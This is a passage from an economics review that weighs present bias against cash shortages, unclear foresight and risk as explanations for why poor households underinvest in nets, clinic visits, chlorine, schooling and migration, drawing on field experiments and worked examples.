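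These households seemed convinced that nets worked. About three-quarters said that an adult without a net was certain to catch malaria within a year, and about as many said that a treated net removed the risk. On average, they expected an episode to cost a working man's household 2,919 rupees (Rs). A single treated net cost Rs 173 on credit, but nearly half of the households bought none.

Mahajan and colleagues assume that beliefs about malaria affect what a household expects to gain later but not what it enjoys today, so if two households differ only in those beliefs, the difference in what they buy indicates how much weight they give to the future. They estimate that about a third of respondents are time-consistent and hardly discount the future. About half are naive, with a β of 0.06, and the remaining sixth are sophisticated, with a β of 0.16. To someone with a β of 0.06, an illness that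 will cost Rs 2,919 counts as only Rs 175 today, almost the price of a net. They calculate that the additional malaria caused by present bias cost the median household about four times the price of a net.

A β of 0.06 is so far below the usual range of 0.7 to 0.9 that other causes are worth considering. People who told an interviewer that malaria was certain may have been exaggerating, since blood tests found it in 11% of household members. If they privately thought the risk was lower, less present bias is needed to explain their reluctance to buy. The credit is also puzzling, because the chance to pay later should have attracted present-biased buyers. Mahajan and colleagues don't model the credit explicitly, and argue that this makes them understate the bias. One could equally conclude that something else discouraged these households from buying.

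To help sort people into types, Mahajan and colleagues used choices such as Rs 10 in one month or Rs 16 in four, and then the same choice with both payments delayed by three months. A quarter of respondents switched from the earlier payment to the later one at least once. But every payment was at least a month away. If "the present" is shorter than a month, β multiplies both payments and can't cause a switch. The researchers need the answers only as an imperfect sign of a person's type, but it is unclear why the answers would indicate present bias in particular.

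The treated nets needed fresh insecticide every six months, so the researchers offered households a way to commit to re-treatment. Households could buy the net alone and pay cash for each re-treatment, or buy a bundle that included two re-treatments in the loan. After six months, owners had re-treated 92% of the bundled nets, compared with 36% of the others. After a year, the figures were 84% and 19%. Households chose their own contract, so part of the gap may be because those keener on re-treatment chose the bundle.

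Surprisingly, naive households bought the bundle more often than sophisticated ones. One reason may be that the bundle gave people longer to pay as well as binding them to a plan. For a single net it cost Rs 30 more, exactly what two re-treatments would have cost in cash at Rs 15 each, so buyers could pay in installments at no extra cost. Even a person who sees no need for commitment may like that. Demand for a commitment device is therefore a less reliable sign of self-knowledge than the simple theory implies.

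### Pupils who had to stay in school

Oreopoulos's evidence that many teenagers leave school too early for their own good comes from a much blunter commitment device, compulsory schooling laws. When governments raised the school-leaving age, pupils who would otherwise have left had to stay, and they were better off as adults as a result. If leaving had been in their interest, being forced to stay should have made them worse off.

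A law keeps people in school whatever their reason for wanting to leave, so its effects don't show what that reason was. Some may have underestimated how much another year would add to their pay, as the Dominican boys did. Others may have worried that it wouldn't pay off for them, or followed friends who were leaving. Evidence of present bias in particular would have to show that pupils changed their plans, for example that they meant to finish the year, or to come back after a break, and then didn't.

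Higher earnings later also don't prove that a pupil gained overall. In the worked example, a law that forced the cash-poor person to enroll would raise her later income from 100 to 130. But she would have only 20 to live on in the first period, and her total satisfaction would fall from 8.294 to 7.863. The present-biased person would gain from the same law by her own long-run valuation. A researcher who saw only their later incomes would conclude that the law helped both. Earnings data also omit the unhappiness of pupils who hate school, though it would have to be very large to outweigh a lasting improvement in adult life.

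### Paying for doctor's visits and not going

High blood pressure should be an ideal setting for commitment contracts because it usually causes no daily symptoms, which makes checkups easy to postpone. In four villages in Punjab, in northern India, a private health company ran weekly clinics where patients could see an experienced doctor for Rs 30, about an hour's pay at the minimum wage. Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Self-control and demand for preventive health*, recruited 1,725 adults who had high blood pressure or were at high risk of it. Everyone learned about the condition and heard the standard advice to see a doctor every two months, or three times during the study.

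The researchers offered a random third of participants a fixed contract. It required Rs 135 up front, which covered Rs 90 in fees for three visits and a Rs 45 deposit. The patient got back Rs 15 of the deposit at each visit. Another third could choose the size of the deposit, including zero. The rest had no contract and paid at each visit. Half of each group also got half-price visits.

| Offer | Bought the contract | Went at least once |
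|---|---|---|
| Full price, no contract | – | 8.9% |
| Full price, fixed contract | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| Full price, chosen deposit | 14.1% | 9.9% |
| Half price, no contract | – | 14.5% |
| Half price, fixed contract | 25.7% | about 13% |
| Half price, chosen deposit | 38.7% | about 13% |

The contracts had no detectable effect on visits, blood pressure or weight. Depending on the contract, 62 to 77% of the people who paid for three visits never made one. In the full-price fixed-contract group, participants bought 136 visits and made 47. Each of those 47 visits would have had to be worth at least Rs 115 to the patient to make up for the wasted payments.

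Bai and colleagues attribute this to partial naivety. They estimate an average β of 0.365, while the β that people expect to have averages 0.795. A patient with a β of 0.37 who expects it to be 0.8 might value a visit's later health benefit at Rs 100 and find the trip as unpleasant as losing Rs 60. In advance she wants to go, because the trip and the Rs 30 fee add up to only 90. She expects the benefit to feel like 80 on the day, so she doubts that she would go if she had to pay the fee then. If she has already paid, only the 60 remains, so she expects to go. She therefore prepays and adds no deposit, as more than 80% of buyers with a free choice did. On the day, the benefit feels like 37 and she stays at home. The fixed contract's refund of Rs 15 wouldn't have been enough to change that, since she needs at least 23.

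The failure to follow through helps distinguish the explanations. Bai and colleagues note in the 2017 version that a lack of cash or information could explain why few people bought contracts, but not why buyers then wasted them. The researchers also looked for more ordinary reasons. A home visit to remind people two weeks before the end had no effect. Patients could go every week for six months, and two-thirds lived within a kilometer of the clinic, so bad luck on a particular day can't explain much. Participants had to pass a comprehension check before buying. Only 6.5% of those who failed to go blamed dissatisfaction with the clinic.

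A critic could say that many buyers never had a firm plan to abandon. Someone had just measured their blood pressure, told them it was dangerous and offered them a remedy. Some would have paid out of politeness, and others out of alarm that faded within days. In the final survey, 12% of buyers mentioned persuasion or social pressure, and others may not have wanted to admit it. Bai and colleagues have no direct evidence of fading alarm but say they can't rule it out. They also cite an experiment by Mariana Carrera and coauthors in which some people accepted contracts to exercise *less*, which suggests that people sometimes agree to a commitment only because a researcher offers it.

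The estimates also suggest that present bias is not the main reason for low attendance. Bai and colleagues calculate how much people value a visit before the day arrives, when present bias plays no part. After subtracting the trouble of going, the average value is about minus Rs 19, and three-quarters of people value a visit at less than Rs 18, which is below the fee. Most participants would therefore have stayed away at full price even with a β of 1. If the visits were really worth far more than that, these people were underinvesting because they underrated the benefit. Partial naivety may well describe the minority who bought contracts and wasted them, but it doesn't explain most of the missed appointments.

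### How strong is the bias?

Laboratory experiments on effort generally find a milder bias. Participants typically decide how much tedious work to do on a future date, then decide again when the date arrives, and present-biased people choose less work the second time. Bai and colleagues cite an average β of 0.9 from an experiment by Ned Augenblick and coauthors, and 0.83 from one by Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. In the worked example, the threshold for enrolling is 0.85, so a person with a β of 0.9 enrolls and a person with a β of 0.83 refuses.

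Choices about money can look almost free of present bias on average. In Odisha, 60% of respondents preferred Rs 10 in one month to Rs 16 in four months, and 57% preferred Rs 10 in four months to Rs 16 in seven. Individuals switched in both directions, but the group was barely more impatient about the nearer pair. None of these payments was immediate, and there are wider doubts about whether choices between dated payments measure impatience at all.

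Estimates from everyday behavior are lower than those from the laboratory. Carrera and coauthors put β at 0.66 for American gym members, compared with 0.365 in the Punjab study. The average for the three groups in Odisha, weighted by size, is about 0.39. People may really be more biased about nets and doctors than about laboratory chores. But when researchers infer β from what people buy or do, any reason for refusing that their model omits pushes the estimate down. Bai and colleagues call their figure "arguably too low" and think that allowing for social pressure or a passing alarm would bring it closer to the laboratory results.

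### Picturing the future in Kenya

A commitment device is meant to work around a person's bias without changing it. John and Orkin (2022), in *Can simple psychological interventions increase preventive health investment?*, instead tried to change how people think about the future. They worked with 3,750 young women in rural Kenya, where a month's supply of chlorine for drinking water costs about 25 cents. Most people there believe chlorine prevents diarrhea, yet before any program only 3% of households in the area used it.

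One group of women attended two sessions in which they imagined different futures that depended on what they did now. A second group practiced making concrete plans and routines. A third met in the same way but talked about Kenyan birds. All three heard the same short lesson on chlorination, so the lesson can't explain any differences between them. A fourth group had no sessions.

Twelve weeks later, researchers made unannounced visits to test the water and found chlorine in 23% of homes in the bird group and about 28% in the visualization group. Planning added about 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between visualization and planning could also be due to chance. Women in the visualization group also saved more and reported 46% fewer episodes of diarrhea per child than the bird group. After almost three years, they were still more likely to say they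 chlorinated their water, but the difference in diarrhea had disappeared.

The effect on chlorination was about the same in villages with and without free chlorine dispensers at the water source, so the sessions helped with some obstacle that free, convenient chlorine had not removed. Still, more than 70% of homes in the visualization group had no detectable chlorine.

John and Orkin found no change in the women's choices between earlier and later payments, or in their choices about when to do tedious work, which suggests that the sessions did not reduce present bias. Both kinds of training made women more confident that their actions could bring about what they wanted. But planning raised confidence without clearly raising chlorination, so confidence is unlikely to be the full explanation.

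John and Orkin's other suggestion draws on a theory by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in which people value the future normally but see it unclearly. Suppose a mother's picture of how chlorine will improve her child's health is so blurred that she gives it only half weight, and gives the other half to the assumption that chlorine will make no difference. A benefit of 10 then counts as 5, as it would for someone with a β of 0.5. This would be as-if discounting, and a clearer picture of the future would reduce it without changing her preferences. Women in the visualization group reported more vivid images of the future, but the researchers measured this only in the survey almost three years later, and they call the evidence suggestive. The women's saving and chlorination had changed while the standard measures of impatience had not, so either the sessions worked through something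 other than impatience or those measures failed to detect a change in it.

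## Whether measured impatience is a preference at all

Economists have long measured patience by offering people choices between earlier and later payments, as John and Orkin did in Kenya. Someone who prefers 250 rupees tomorrow to 300 in three months may be short of cash this week, or may have only a vague idea of what the money will be worth to her later. In the first case her choice is evidence of a credit constraint, and in the second, of missing information. Economists usually infer instead that she prefers the present, and use that preference to explain why she puts off going to the clinic.

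### Dated payments as interest rates

Suppose a woman regularly borrows from a neighbor who charges 20% a week. If a researcher tries to measure her patience by offering her 300 francs next week or a smaller sum today, her answers will measure the neighbor's interest rate instead. She should take 260 francs today however patient she is, because it pays off a debt that would otherwise grow to 312 by next week. She should turn down 240 however impatient she is, because she can borrow 250 today and repay it with the 300.

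Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, show that this holds for small payments even if she neither borrows nor repays in response and spends each payment on the day she gets it. Someone who can borrow at 20% a week has already adjusted her spending until one more franc today is worth as much to her as 1.2 francs next week.

In one example, two people each have an income of 3 now and 3 later, can borrow and save at zero interest, and get satisfaction in each period equal to the logarithm of what they spend. The patient person gives later satisfaction full weight (δ = 1) and spends 3 in each period. The impatient person gives it half weight (δ = ½), borrows 1, and spends 4 now and 2 later. A small extra payment is worth ⅓ per unit to the patient person in either period. To the impatient person it is worth ¼ now and ½ × ½ = ¼ later. Both are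 therefore indifferent between equal small payments now and later, so a researcher would have to look at their spending to tell them apart.

A household that can neither borrow nor save is at the other extreme. It spends each payment when it arrives, so its average choices over many weeks do reflect β and δ. Dean and Sautmann expect most poor households to fall between the extremes, with borrowing getting more expensive as savings run down. Such a household should look more impatient after a bad week than after a good one.

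An urgent need for cash makes the standard test for present bias hard to interpret. The test compares a choice between money today and money next week with a choice between money next week and money the week after. A patient woman whose roof has just blown off will want money today, but may be willing to wait when both dates are in the future. She would appear present-biased on this test even if her β is 1, which means she has no present bias.

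Group averages are more informative. Dean and Sautmann show that, if the economy is stable and shocks are independent, a group can be more impatient on average about the nearer pair of dates only if some of its members are present-biased. But a group that is equally impatient on average about both pairs may still contain many present-biased people.

### Good and bad weeks in Bamako

Dean and Sautmann tested their argument on 1,013 poor households with young children in Bamako, Mali, in 2012. In each of three consecutive weeks, household heads made eight choices between a sum today, which ranged from 50 to 400 CFA francs, and 300 francs (about 60 US cents) a week later. They then faced the same choices with both dates moved a week later. Surveyors paid out one choice at random, and they visited every week anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort.

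The answers give a rate of exchange, the number of francs next week that a household values as much as one franc today. Dean and Sautmann compared each household with itself in other weeks:

| What happened that week | Change in the number of francs next week that match one today |
|---|---|
| $100 more income from sources outside the household's control, such as rent or formal transfers | −0.41 |
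| An unexpected loss, breakage or illness | +0.26 to +0.28 |
| $100 more added to savings | −0.18 to −0.39 |
| $100 more total spending | +0.18 to +0.20 |

None of these should matter if people ignored their finances when choosing, or could borrow freely at a fixed rate. The last row looks odd because people usually spend more when they feel rich, but it makes sense if families spend more in weeks when something has gone wrong. The link was strongest for food and household necessities.

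Impatience had almost no relation to wages and other labor income. This is evidence against the possibility that the household's mood changed first and an impatient week led it to earn and spend differently, because impatience should then have moved most closely with income the household controls.

The level of impatience is harder to explain by interest rates. On average, households treated one franc today as equal to about 4.7 next week, which is more than any lender charges. Among people whose answers varied, the median was 1.75, which is still 75% interest a week. Dean and Sautmann suggest that borrowing such tiny sums may not be worth the trouble, or that some people doubted the surveyor would come back. A windfall of $100, well above the average household's weekly income of $59, changed the average rate by less than a tenth. A shortage of cash clearly affected people's answers, but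 most of the measured impatience in Bamako must have some other source, which could include a taste for the present.

Three earlier studies found no relation between people's finances and their measured discount rates. This doesn't show that impatience is a fixed taste, because households with enough savings to absorb a bad week would show no relation however they made their choices.

### Paydays, savings accounts and bank credit

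Payday brings a predictable change in cash. In choice experiments, the economists Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang found that people made more present-biased choices before payday than after, but that their attitudes to risk did not change, according to Carvalho, Prina and Sydnor (2015), in *The Effect of Saving on Risk Attitudes and Intertemporal Choices*. It would be strange for a deep preference to come and go with the pay cycle, but someone who is short of money until Friday has good reason to want a payment today, and much less reason to hurry when both payments fall after Friday.

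Carvalho, Silvia Prina and Justin Sydnor studied a more lasting change in Nepal. A bank used public lotteries to offer simple savings accounts to about half of 1,236 households in poor settlements around Pokhara. A year later, 82% of those offered an account had one, and the typical balance was more than a third of a week's income. The researchers asked people to choose between 300 rupees in one month and 330 in two months. About 56% of those offered an account said they would wait, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could just barely explain.

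Those choices were hypothetical. When people divided real money between two dates, those offered accounts again appeared more patient, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. A fuller model of the same choices put that group's yearly discount rate about two percentage points *higher*, which would mean less patience, but this difference could also easily be due to chance. The change in attitudes to risk was clearer. About 10% of those offered an account chose a guaranteed 20 rupees over a gamble with a higher average payoff, compared with 14% of the others.

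Even a clear increase in patience would have had two possible explanations. Having savings makes waiting easier, but the habit of saving might also change how people feel about the future. Carvalho and colleagues can't separate the two. They find signs that people considered the experimental choices separately from the rest of their finances. That would favor a change in preferences, but it fits poorly with the results from Mali.

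*Explaining environmental health behaviors* (Atmadja, Sills and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern in a larger survey, of more than 10,000 households in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Discount rates were lower among households that could borrow 5,000 rupees, about $100, from a formal lender, and also among better-off households and women. Households with lower discount rates were more likely to take precautions against disease, from washing their hands to building a latrine, even after the researchers controlled for economic status, access to credit and beliefs about disease.

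That last result seems to support the idea that impatience is a taste, because the link between discounting and prevention remains after accounting for credit. But a single yes-or-no question about a loan is a crude measure of how hard it is to find money in a given week. Nobody assigned the credit at random either, so patient people may have been better at keeping up a relationship with a bank. Atmadja and colleagues themselves don't treat their discount rate as pure taste. They define it to include whatever makes people favor the present, such as being unable to borrow or having better uses for the money.

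### How a patient person comes to discount

Missing information can also make people look impatient, even when they aren't short of cash. John and Orkin interpreted their results in Kenya using a theory of how this happens. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) begins with someone who cares about every future date as much as today but has to guess what a future payoff will be worth to her.

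Call the true worth *u*. Before she thinks about this payoff in particular, she knows only that payoffs of this kind average zero, with variance σᵤ². She then imagines it and forms an impression

*s* = *u* + ε,

where the error ε averages zero. Her impression is therefore correct on average. But distant events are harder to imagine, so the variance of the error grows with the delay *t* and equals σ_ε²*t*.

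By Bayes' rule, the best estimate weights each piece of information by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

estimate = [*s*/(σ_ε²*t*) + 0/σᵤ²] ÷ [1/(σ_ε²*t*) + 1/σᵤ²].

Multiplying top and bottom by σ_ε²*t* gives

estimate = *s*/(1 + α*t*), where α = σ_ε²/σᵤ².

Since *s* equals *u* on average, her average estimate is *u*/(1 + α*t*), so she marks down a distant payoff as if she were impatient. This is sensible because very large payoffs are rare, and a faint impression of one is more likely to be too high than too low.

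With α = 0.25, the weights are as follows, next to those of a truly impatient person with a constant δ of 0.8:

| Periods of delay | Patient person with an unclear view of the future | Impatient person, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The first column of weights falls quickly and then flattens out. This is hyperbolic discounting, a shape psychologists often find, and it leads people to change their minds. If this person is offered 10 now or 12 one period later, she values the later payoff at 9.6 on average and takes the 10. If she is offered the same pair four periods in advance, she values them at 5 and 5.33 and prefers to wait, but she switches to the 10 when the time comes. She would not pay to prevent the switch, because she expects to see the options more clearly by then.

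In the worked example from the first section, schooling pays 30 one period later, and a person enrolls only if she expects more than 25. With α = 0.25, she estimates the payoff at 24 on average and turns schooling down if she treats that estimate as certain. Her finances are sound, she is perfectly patient, and her impression of schooling is right on average.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that payoffs of this kind average zero. Gabaix and Laibson defend it partly by arguing that good and bad events are both common. But someone who thinks schooling typically pays 20 moves her estimate toward 20 instead of zero, arrives at 28, and enrolls. If she thinks it typically pays 50, she arrives at 34, which is too high. An unclear view of the future discourages investment only among people who start with low expectations, as the Dominican boys did when they judged schooling by the few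 educated adults they knew.

If poor foresight causes discounting, then experience and time to think should reduce it. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% a second in an abstract computer task but very little when the same trade-off resembled foraging. In a study of people by Alex Imas and coauthors, participants who had to wait an hour before dividing a task between the present and a later date chose more patiently than those who decided at once. These results are hard to explain if impatience is a fixed taste.

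### People who are unsure of their own answers

Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, tested this family of ideas by asking people how sure they were of their valuations. Participants chose between restaurant-delivery vouchers valid at different dates, or between hypothetical sums of money. After each choice, they said how likely it was that their true valuation lay within the range they had just given. The researchers call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty.

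People with more doubt about their answers treated short and long delays as more alike. Suppose that, on reflection, someone would value $100 at $95 today if it comes soon and at $20 if it comes many years from now. If she is unsure and gives half the weight to a default of $50, her answers become $72.50 and $35. She looks too impatient about the short delay and too patient about the long one. Enke and Graeber found this pattern, and the tendency to seem less impatient over longer delays was five times as strong among people who reported some doubt as among those who reported none.

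This result supports the general idea of noisy judgment, but not Gabaix and Laibson's exact version. In their version, people shrink their estimates toward zero, so more noise should make them more impatient at every delay, but Enke and Graeber's unsure participants were less impatient over very long delays. Enke and Graeber attribute the noise to how people handle the delay, while Gabaix and Laibson attribute it to how people judge the payoff.

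Enke and Graeber also increased the noise directly, by hiding the options in a math problem. People became less sure of their answers, and the hyperbolic pattern grew stronger. Unsure participants were twice as likely to change a decision when told what professional economists advised, which someone expressing a settled preference would have little reason to do.

But people are often more impatient about a given delay when it starts today than when it starts later, and this tendency was unrelated to how unsure they were. Enke and Graeber had predicted this before running the experiment, because the delay is equally long in both choices. They conclude that noise accounts for much of the steep discounting over short delays that researchers often attribute to present bias, but does not explain why people are more impatient when a delay starts today.

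Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, asked why people are more patient about large sums than small ones. In their version of the theory, people can picture the future more clearly with effort, and they make more effort when more is at stake. The discounting parameter α then becomes 1/(*b* × size of the reward), where *b* measures how strongly effort responds to the stakes. If *b* is 0.04, α is 0.25 for a reward of 100 and 2.5 for a reward of 10. After one period of delay, the larger reward keeps 80% of its value and the smaller one keeps 29%.

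The theory also predicts more erratic choices about small rewards, because people picture them less clearly. This model fitted data from 1,284 people, who had each made 27 choices, much better than the standard hyperbolic and present-bias models did. In Gershman and Bhui's own experiment with 221 people, some predicted patterns appeared again, but a hyperbolic model with separate adjustments for reward size fitted best. The evidence for their specific mechanism is therefore mixed. If the mechanism is right, unclear foresight should matter less for three years of secondary school than for a 60-cent bed net, unless a fourteen-year-old can't clearly picture life at thirty however hard they try.

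### When the reward grows slowly

Risk and poverty can have the same effect without any confusion about the future. Tannira and Bettencourt write the value of a reward collected at time τ as *V*(τ) = *R*(τ)*G*(τ), where *R* is the size of the reward, which usually grows if one waits, and *G* is the weight on that date. The value therefore grows at the rate

γ_R − γ_G,

the growth rate of the reward minus the discount rate. A person should wait as long as the difference is positive. Taking three points off the growth of the reward has exactly the same effect on her behavior as adding three points to her discount rate, so an observer who sees only when she stops waiting can't tell the two apart.

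Risk reduces what a risk-averse person gains by waiting. If a reward grows by *g* a year on average with volatility σ, a person with risk aversion η values it as if it grew at *g* − ησ²/2 for certain. With average growth of 8%, volatility of 20% and risk aversion of 2, risk lowers the equivalent certain growth rate by 4 percentage points, to 4% a year. A person with a discount rate of 5% will therefore take the money now. An observer who ignored the risk and assumed she was turning down 8% growth would conclude that her discount rate was above 8%.

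Living close to subsistence has a similar effect even without risk, because even a small cut in spending is very painful. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, a person who needs *c̄* to live on and spends *c* requires an extra return of η*c*/(*c* − *c̄*) for each point of growth in her spending. Suppose she needs 40, has the same risk aversion of 2 (η = 2) and doesn't discount the future at all. If she spends 400, she will choose to let her spending grow by 2% a year as long as saving earns about 4.4%. If she spends 50, saving has to earn 20% for her to choose the same growth. A standard test would classify her as very impatient in the second case, although only her circumstances have changed.

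Doubt about whether a reward will arrive can reproduce the hyperbolic curve. Suppose a villager thinks a research team is equally likely to be one that always pays its debts or one that has a 50% chance of disappearing each year. Her chance of being paid is then 75% after one year, 62.5% after two and about 56% after three. The first year of waiting reduces the reward's expected value by a quarter, and the third by only a tenth. Under one common assumption about how the possible risks are distributed, a reward due in *t* years gets an average weight of 1/(1 + *ht*), where *h* is the average yearly risk of losing it. Gabaix and Laibson derive the same formula from unclear foresight. Researchers therefore can't tell from a hyperbolic curve alone whether people doubt the payer, have trouble imagining the payoff or simply prefer the present.

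Tannira and Bettencourt do not derive the β form of present bias. They recommend that experimenters vary the growth and volatility of a reward separately from the chance of losing it.

### Why effort is a better test than money

Economists who favor present bias as an explanation can accept most of this criticism, because it applies mainly to money. Their theory concerns when people enjoy or suffer something, and money that arrives today need not be spent today. If people can save or borrow even a little, their choices between dated payments should show little present bias, even if they are present-biased. This helps explain why such choices showed no present bias on average in Mali and Nepal and almost none in Odisha, and why those results are only weak evidence against the theory.

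People can't borrow effort from a bank, and Dean and Sautmann suggest using it in place of money to measure impatience, though participants can still partly offset the assigned work by rescheduling other chores. The average β in the effort experiments in the previous section was between 0.8 and 0.9. A shortage of cash doesn't easily explain why it was below 1, because participants don't need cash to do the task.

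Unclear foresight is a more serious alternative explanation. A dull task may seem milder a week ahead than on the day, and Imas's participants became more patient about such a task after an hour to think. Mistakes that persist despite experience count against this explanation. The maize farmers in western Kenya knew the walk to market well, yet most of those who planned to use fertilizer didn't. Unclear foresight doesn't easily explain that, though having nowhere safe to keep money still could.

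Willingness to pay for commitment is in principle the best test for telling present bias from unclear foresight. A person who sees the future unclearly wants to keep her options open, while a present-biased person who knows her weakness may pay to restrict them. Gabaix and Laibson point out that in most experiments people will pay little or nothing for commitment. That fits their theory, but it fits naive present bias equally well. The patients in Punjab who paid full price in advance for doctor's visits gained nothing except commitment, which unclear foresight doesn't explain. But Enke and Graeber mention work by Mariana Carrera and coauthors that identifies noise as one source of demand for commitment.

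### Observations that still separate the explanations

| Observation | Present bias | Shortage of cash | Unclear view of the payoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices over money become more patient after a windfall | not predicted | predicted | not predicted | predicted, if the windfall makes losses easier to bear |
| People agree to unpleasant work in advance, then put it off on the day | predicted | not predicted | predicted, but should fade with experience | not predicted |
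| People pay to remove one of their own later options | predicted, if they foresee the problem | only to protect money from relatives or theft | not predicted | not predicted |
| Time to think makes choices more patient | not predicted | not predicted | predicted | not predicted |
| A credible guarantee of payment makes choices more patient | not predicted | not predicted | not predicted | predicted |

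The table shows each cause acting alone, but when several act together, a single observation is weak evidence. A windfall, for example, might help people think more clearly by relieving worry. Combinations of observations are more convincing. If someone has the money, has done the task many times, has had a day to think about it and still pays to restrict her own later choices, only present bias explains her behavior well. If her measured discount rate halves after payday or after an hour's thought, a researcher who uses the original figure to explain why she has no bed net is probably mistaking a shortage of cash or uncertainty for impatience.

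## What happens when several explanations are tested together

Most of the experiments so far compared people who got one remedy with people who got nothing, which makes it hard to rank the explanations. If information keeps pupils in school in one country and loans do so in another, the difference may come from the schools or the prices. Trials with several arms avoid this problem by randomly offering different remedies to people in the same place. Their results are still easy to misread, because many people face more than one obstacle.

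### Two obstacles at once

A hypothetical pupil is both short of cash and misinformed. She has 40 now and will have 100 later, and she can't borrow. She could attend a school that costs 20 and pays 30, but she thinks it pays only 15. A researcher can tell her what the school really pays, lend her the fee without interest, or do both. The table shows the satisfaction she expects if she enrolls. If she doesn't enroll, her satisfaction is 8.294.

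| | No loan | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| **No facts** | ln 20 + ln 115 = 7.741, refuses | ln 40 + ln 95 = 8.243, refuses |
| **Facts** | ln 20 + ln 130 = 7.863, refuses | ln 40 + ln 110 = 8.389, **enrolls** |

If she gets only the facts, she still has to live on 20 while she studies. Giving her the loan without the facts doesn't help either, because she expects to owe 20 and gain 15. A researcher who tried only one remedy would find no effect and might reject the explanation behind it, even though her lack of cash and her mistaken belief are both keeping her out.

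Now take 100 pupils. Suppose 20 enroll anyway, 10 lack only the facts, 10 lack only the fee, 40 lack both, and 20 would never enroll. Facts alone raise enrollment from 20 to 30, and so does the loan alone, but together they raise it to 80. As long as neither remedy puts anybody off,

(gain from both) − (gain from facts) − (gain from loan) = *B* − *E*,

where *B* is the number of pupils who need both remedies and *E* is the number who would enroll with either one. Here the difference is 60 − 10 − 10 = 40.

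It is hard to measure how much one remedy's effect changes when people also receive the other. In a trial with four equal groups (neither remedy, each one alone, and both), the standard error of this difference is twice that of the average effect of one remedy, so a trial needs four times as many people to estimate it as precisely. Few trials are that large. In Jensen's study in the Dominican Republic, the poorer half of the boys learned how much more educated workers earn but did not stay in school longer. They may well have needed money as well as information, but Jensen could not check this because no group received both.

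### Facts against money

In the main trial in *Keeping the Doctor Away*, Jennifer Meredith, Jonathan Robinson and their coauthors sold shoes that protect Kenyan children from worms. They varied the price, whether families heard about the health risk, whether they had extra cash, and whether the offer went to a woman or a man. Lower prices, cash and offers to women all raised demand. Information about the risk did not raise demand, even though families learned it. The researchers found the same results for price and information in three smaller studies of soap and multivitamins in Guatemala, India and Uganda.

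The families learned the facts, so the null result can't be explained by a failure to take in the message. They may still have faced two obstacles, and been convinced that shoes were worth buying but unable to pay for them. J-PAL describes price as the remaining barrier, and the effect of cash fits that. The result for women doesn't fit any of the four explanations. If a wife buys shoes that her husband would have refused, the family's refusal was partly due to a disagreement about how to spend money.

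A trial in northern Bangladesh compared information with money for a much larger decision, whether to send a family member to look for work in a city. Work in the region is scarce in the weeks before the rice harvest, and many families go hungry. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014), in *Under-investment in a Profitable Technology*, studied 1,900 households in 100 villages in 2008. Some households heard about jobs and wages in nearby cities. Others heard the same information and were also offered $8.50, roughly the bus fare, if someone migrated. A third group got that offer as an interest-free loan, and a fourth got nothing.

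| Offer | Households that sent a migrant |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% |
| Facts about jobs | 36% |
| Facts and a grant | 59% |
| Facts and a loan | 57% |

A general lack of information about city jobs evidently wasn't enough to explain why people stayed at home. The loan worked almost as well as the grant, so most of these families didn't need the money to be a gift. But every group that got money also got the information, so the trial can't show whether the information helped once people could pay for the journey.

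A family that put aside 17 cents a week would have the $8.50 bus fare within a year, so lacking the fare may not explain why families stayed home. Families in the money groups also ate better, and Bryan and colleagues found that they were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to migrate again one and three years after the offer ended. The researchers think migration is a risky experiment, in which each family has to find out whether its own member can get work, and the poorest can't afford a failed trip. This is consistent with the repeat migration, because a family that has found an employer faces less risk the next year. But when Bryan and colleagues put numbers into a model of families who plan ahead and can save, risk alone could not easily explain why so many stayed home. Present bias or some other obstacle to saving may also have contributed.

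Later trials of the same idea gave mixed results. GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh*, a review by a charity evaluator, describes a 2014 trial that varied how many households in a village got the offer. Among the households that received it, the offer raised migration by 25 percentage points in villages where about 14% got it and by 40 points where about 70% did, perhaps because traveling with neighbors makes the journey less risky. In 2017, the charity Evidence Action tested the program with loans to more than 40,000 households and found that it did not increase migration, income or consumption.

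Evidence Action suspected that the program had been carried out badly. It closed the program after a further problem with its local partner, but stressed that it wasn't claiming such subsidies never work. If staff had lent mainly to people who were leaving anyway, the loans would have changed little, even if lack of money kept other families at home. So the failure doesn't refute that explanation, but it is a good reason not to assume the earlier effects would be as large elsewhere.

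### Help with a form

American students who want federal grants or loans for college have to complete a long form called the FAFSA. In *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (Bettinger, Long and colleagues, 2012), tax preparers in Ohio and North Carolina helped some low-income families fill it in and told them how much aid they could get. Other families got the information without the help, and a comparison group got neither. According to J-PAL, the sample was 26,162 people at 156 tax offices.

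Among high school seniors whose parents got both information and help with the financial aid form, 36% completed two years of college within three years, compared with 28% in the comparison group. Families who got only the information did no better than the comparison group. In an earlier version of the study, Bettinger and colleagues report that information alone had no significant effect even on whether people submitted the form.

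This null result is only for information about *aid*. Nobody in the trial told pupils what college pays, so the result shouldn't count against the view that they misjudge it. As in Bangladesh, the trial left out one of the four possible combinations. No group got help without the information, so the trial can't show whether help alone would have been enough. It does show that a family may be short of money because it can't get through the paperwork, even though the government is willing to lend.

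Filling in the form is a nuisance now but brings a larger gain later, so present bias could explain why families put it off, much as Duflo, Kremer and Robinson used it to explain why farmers put off the walk to buy fertilizer. But confusion about the questions would also make families put it off. A tax preparer who fills in the form removes both the confusion and the delay.

### Credit against attention in Nairobi

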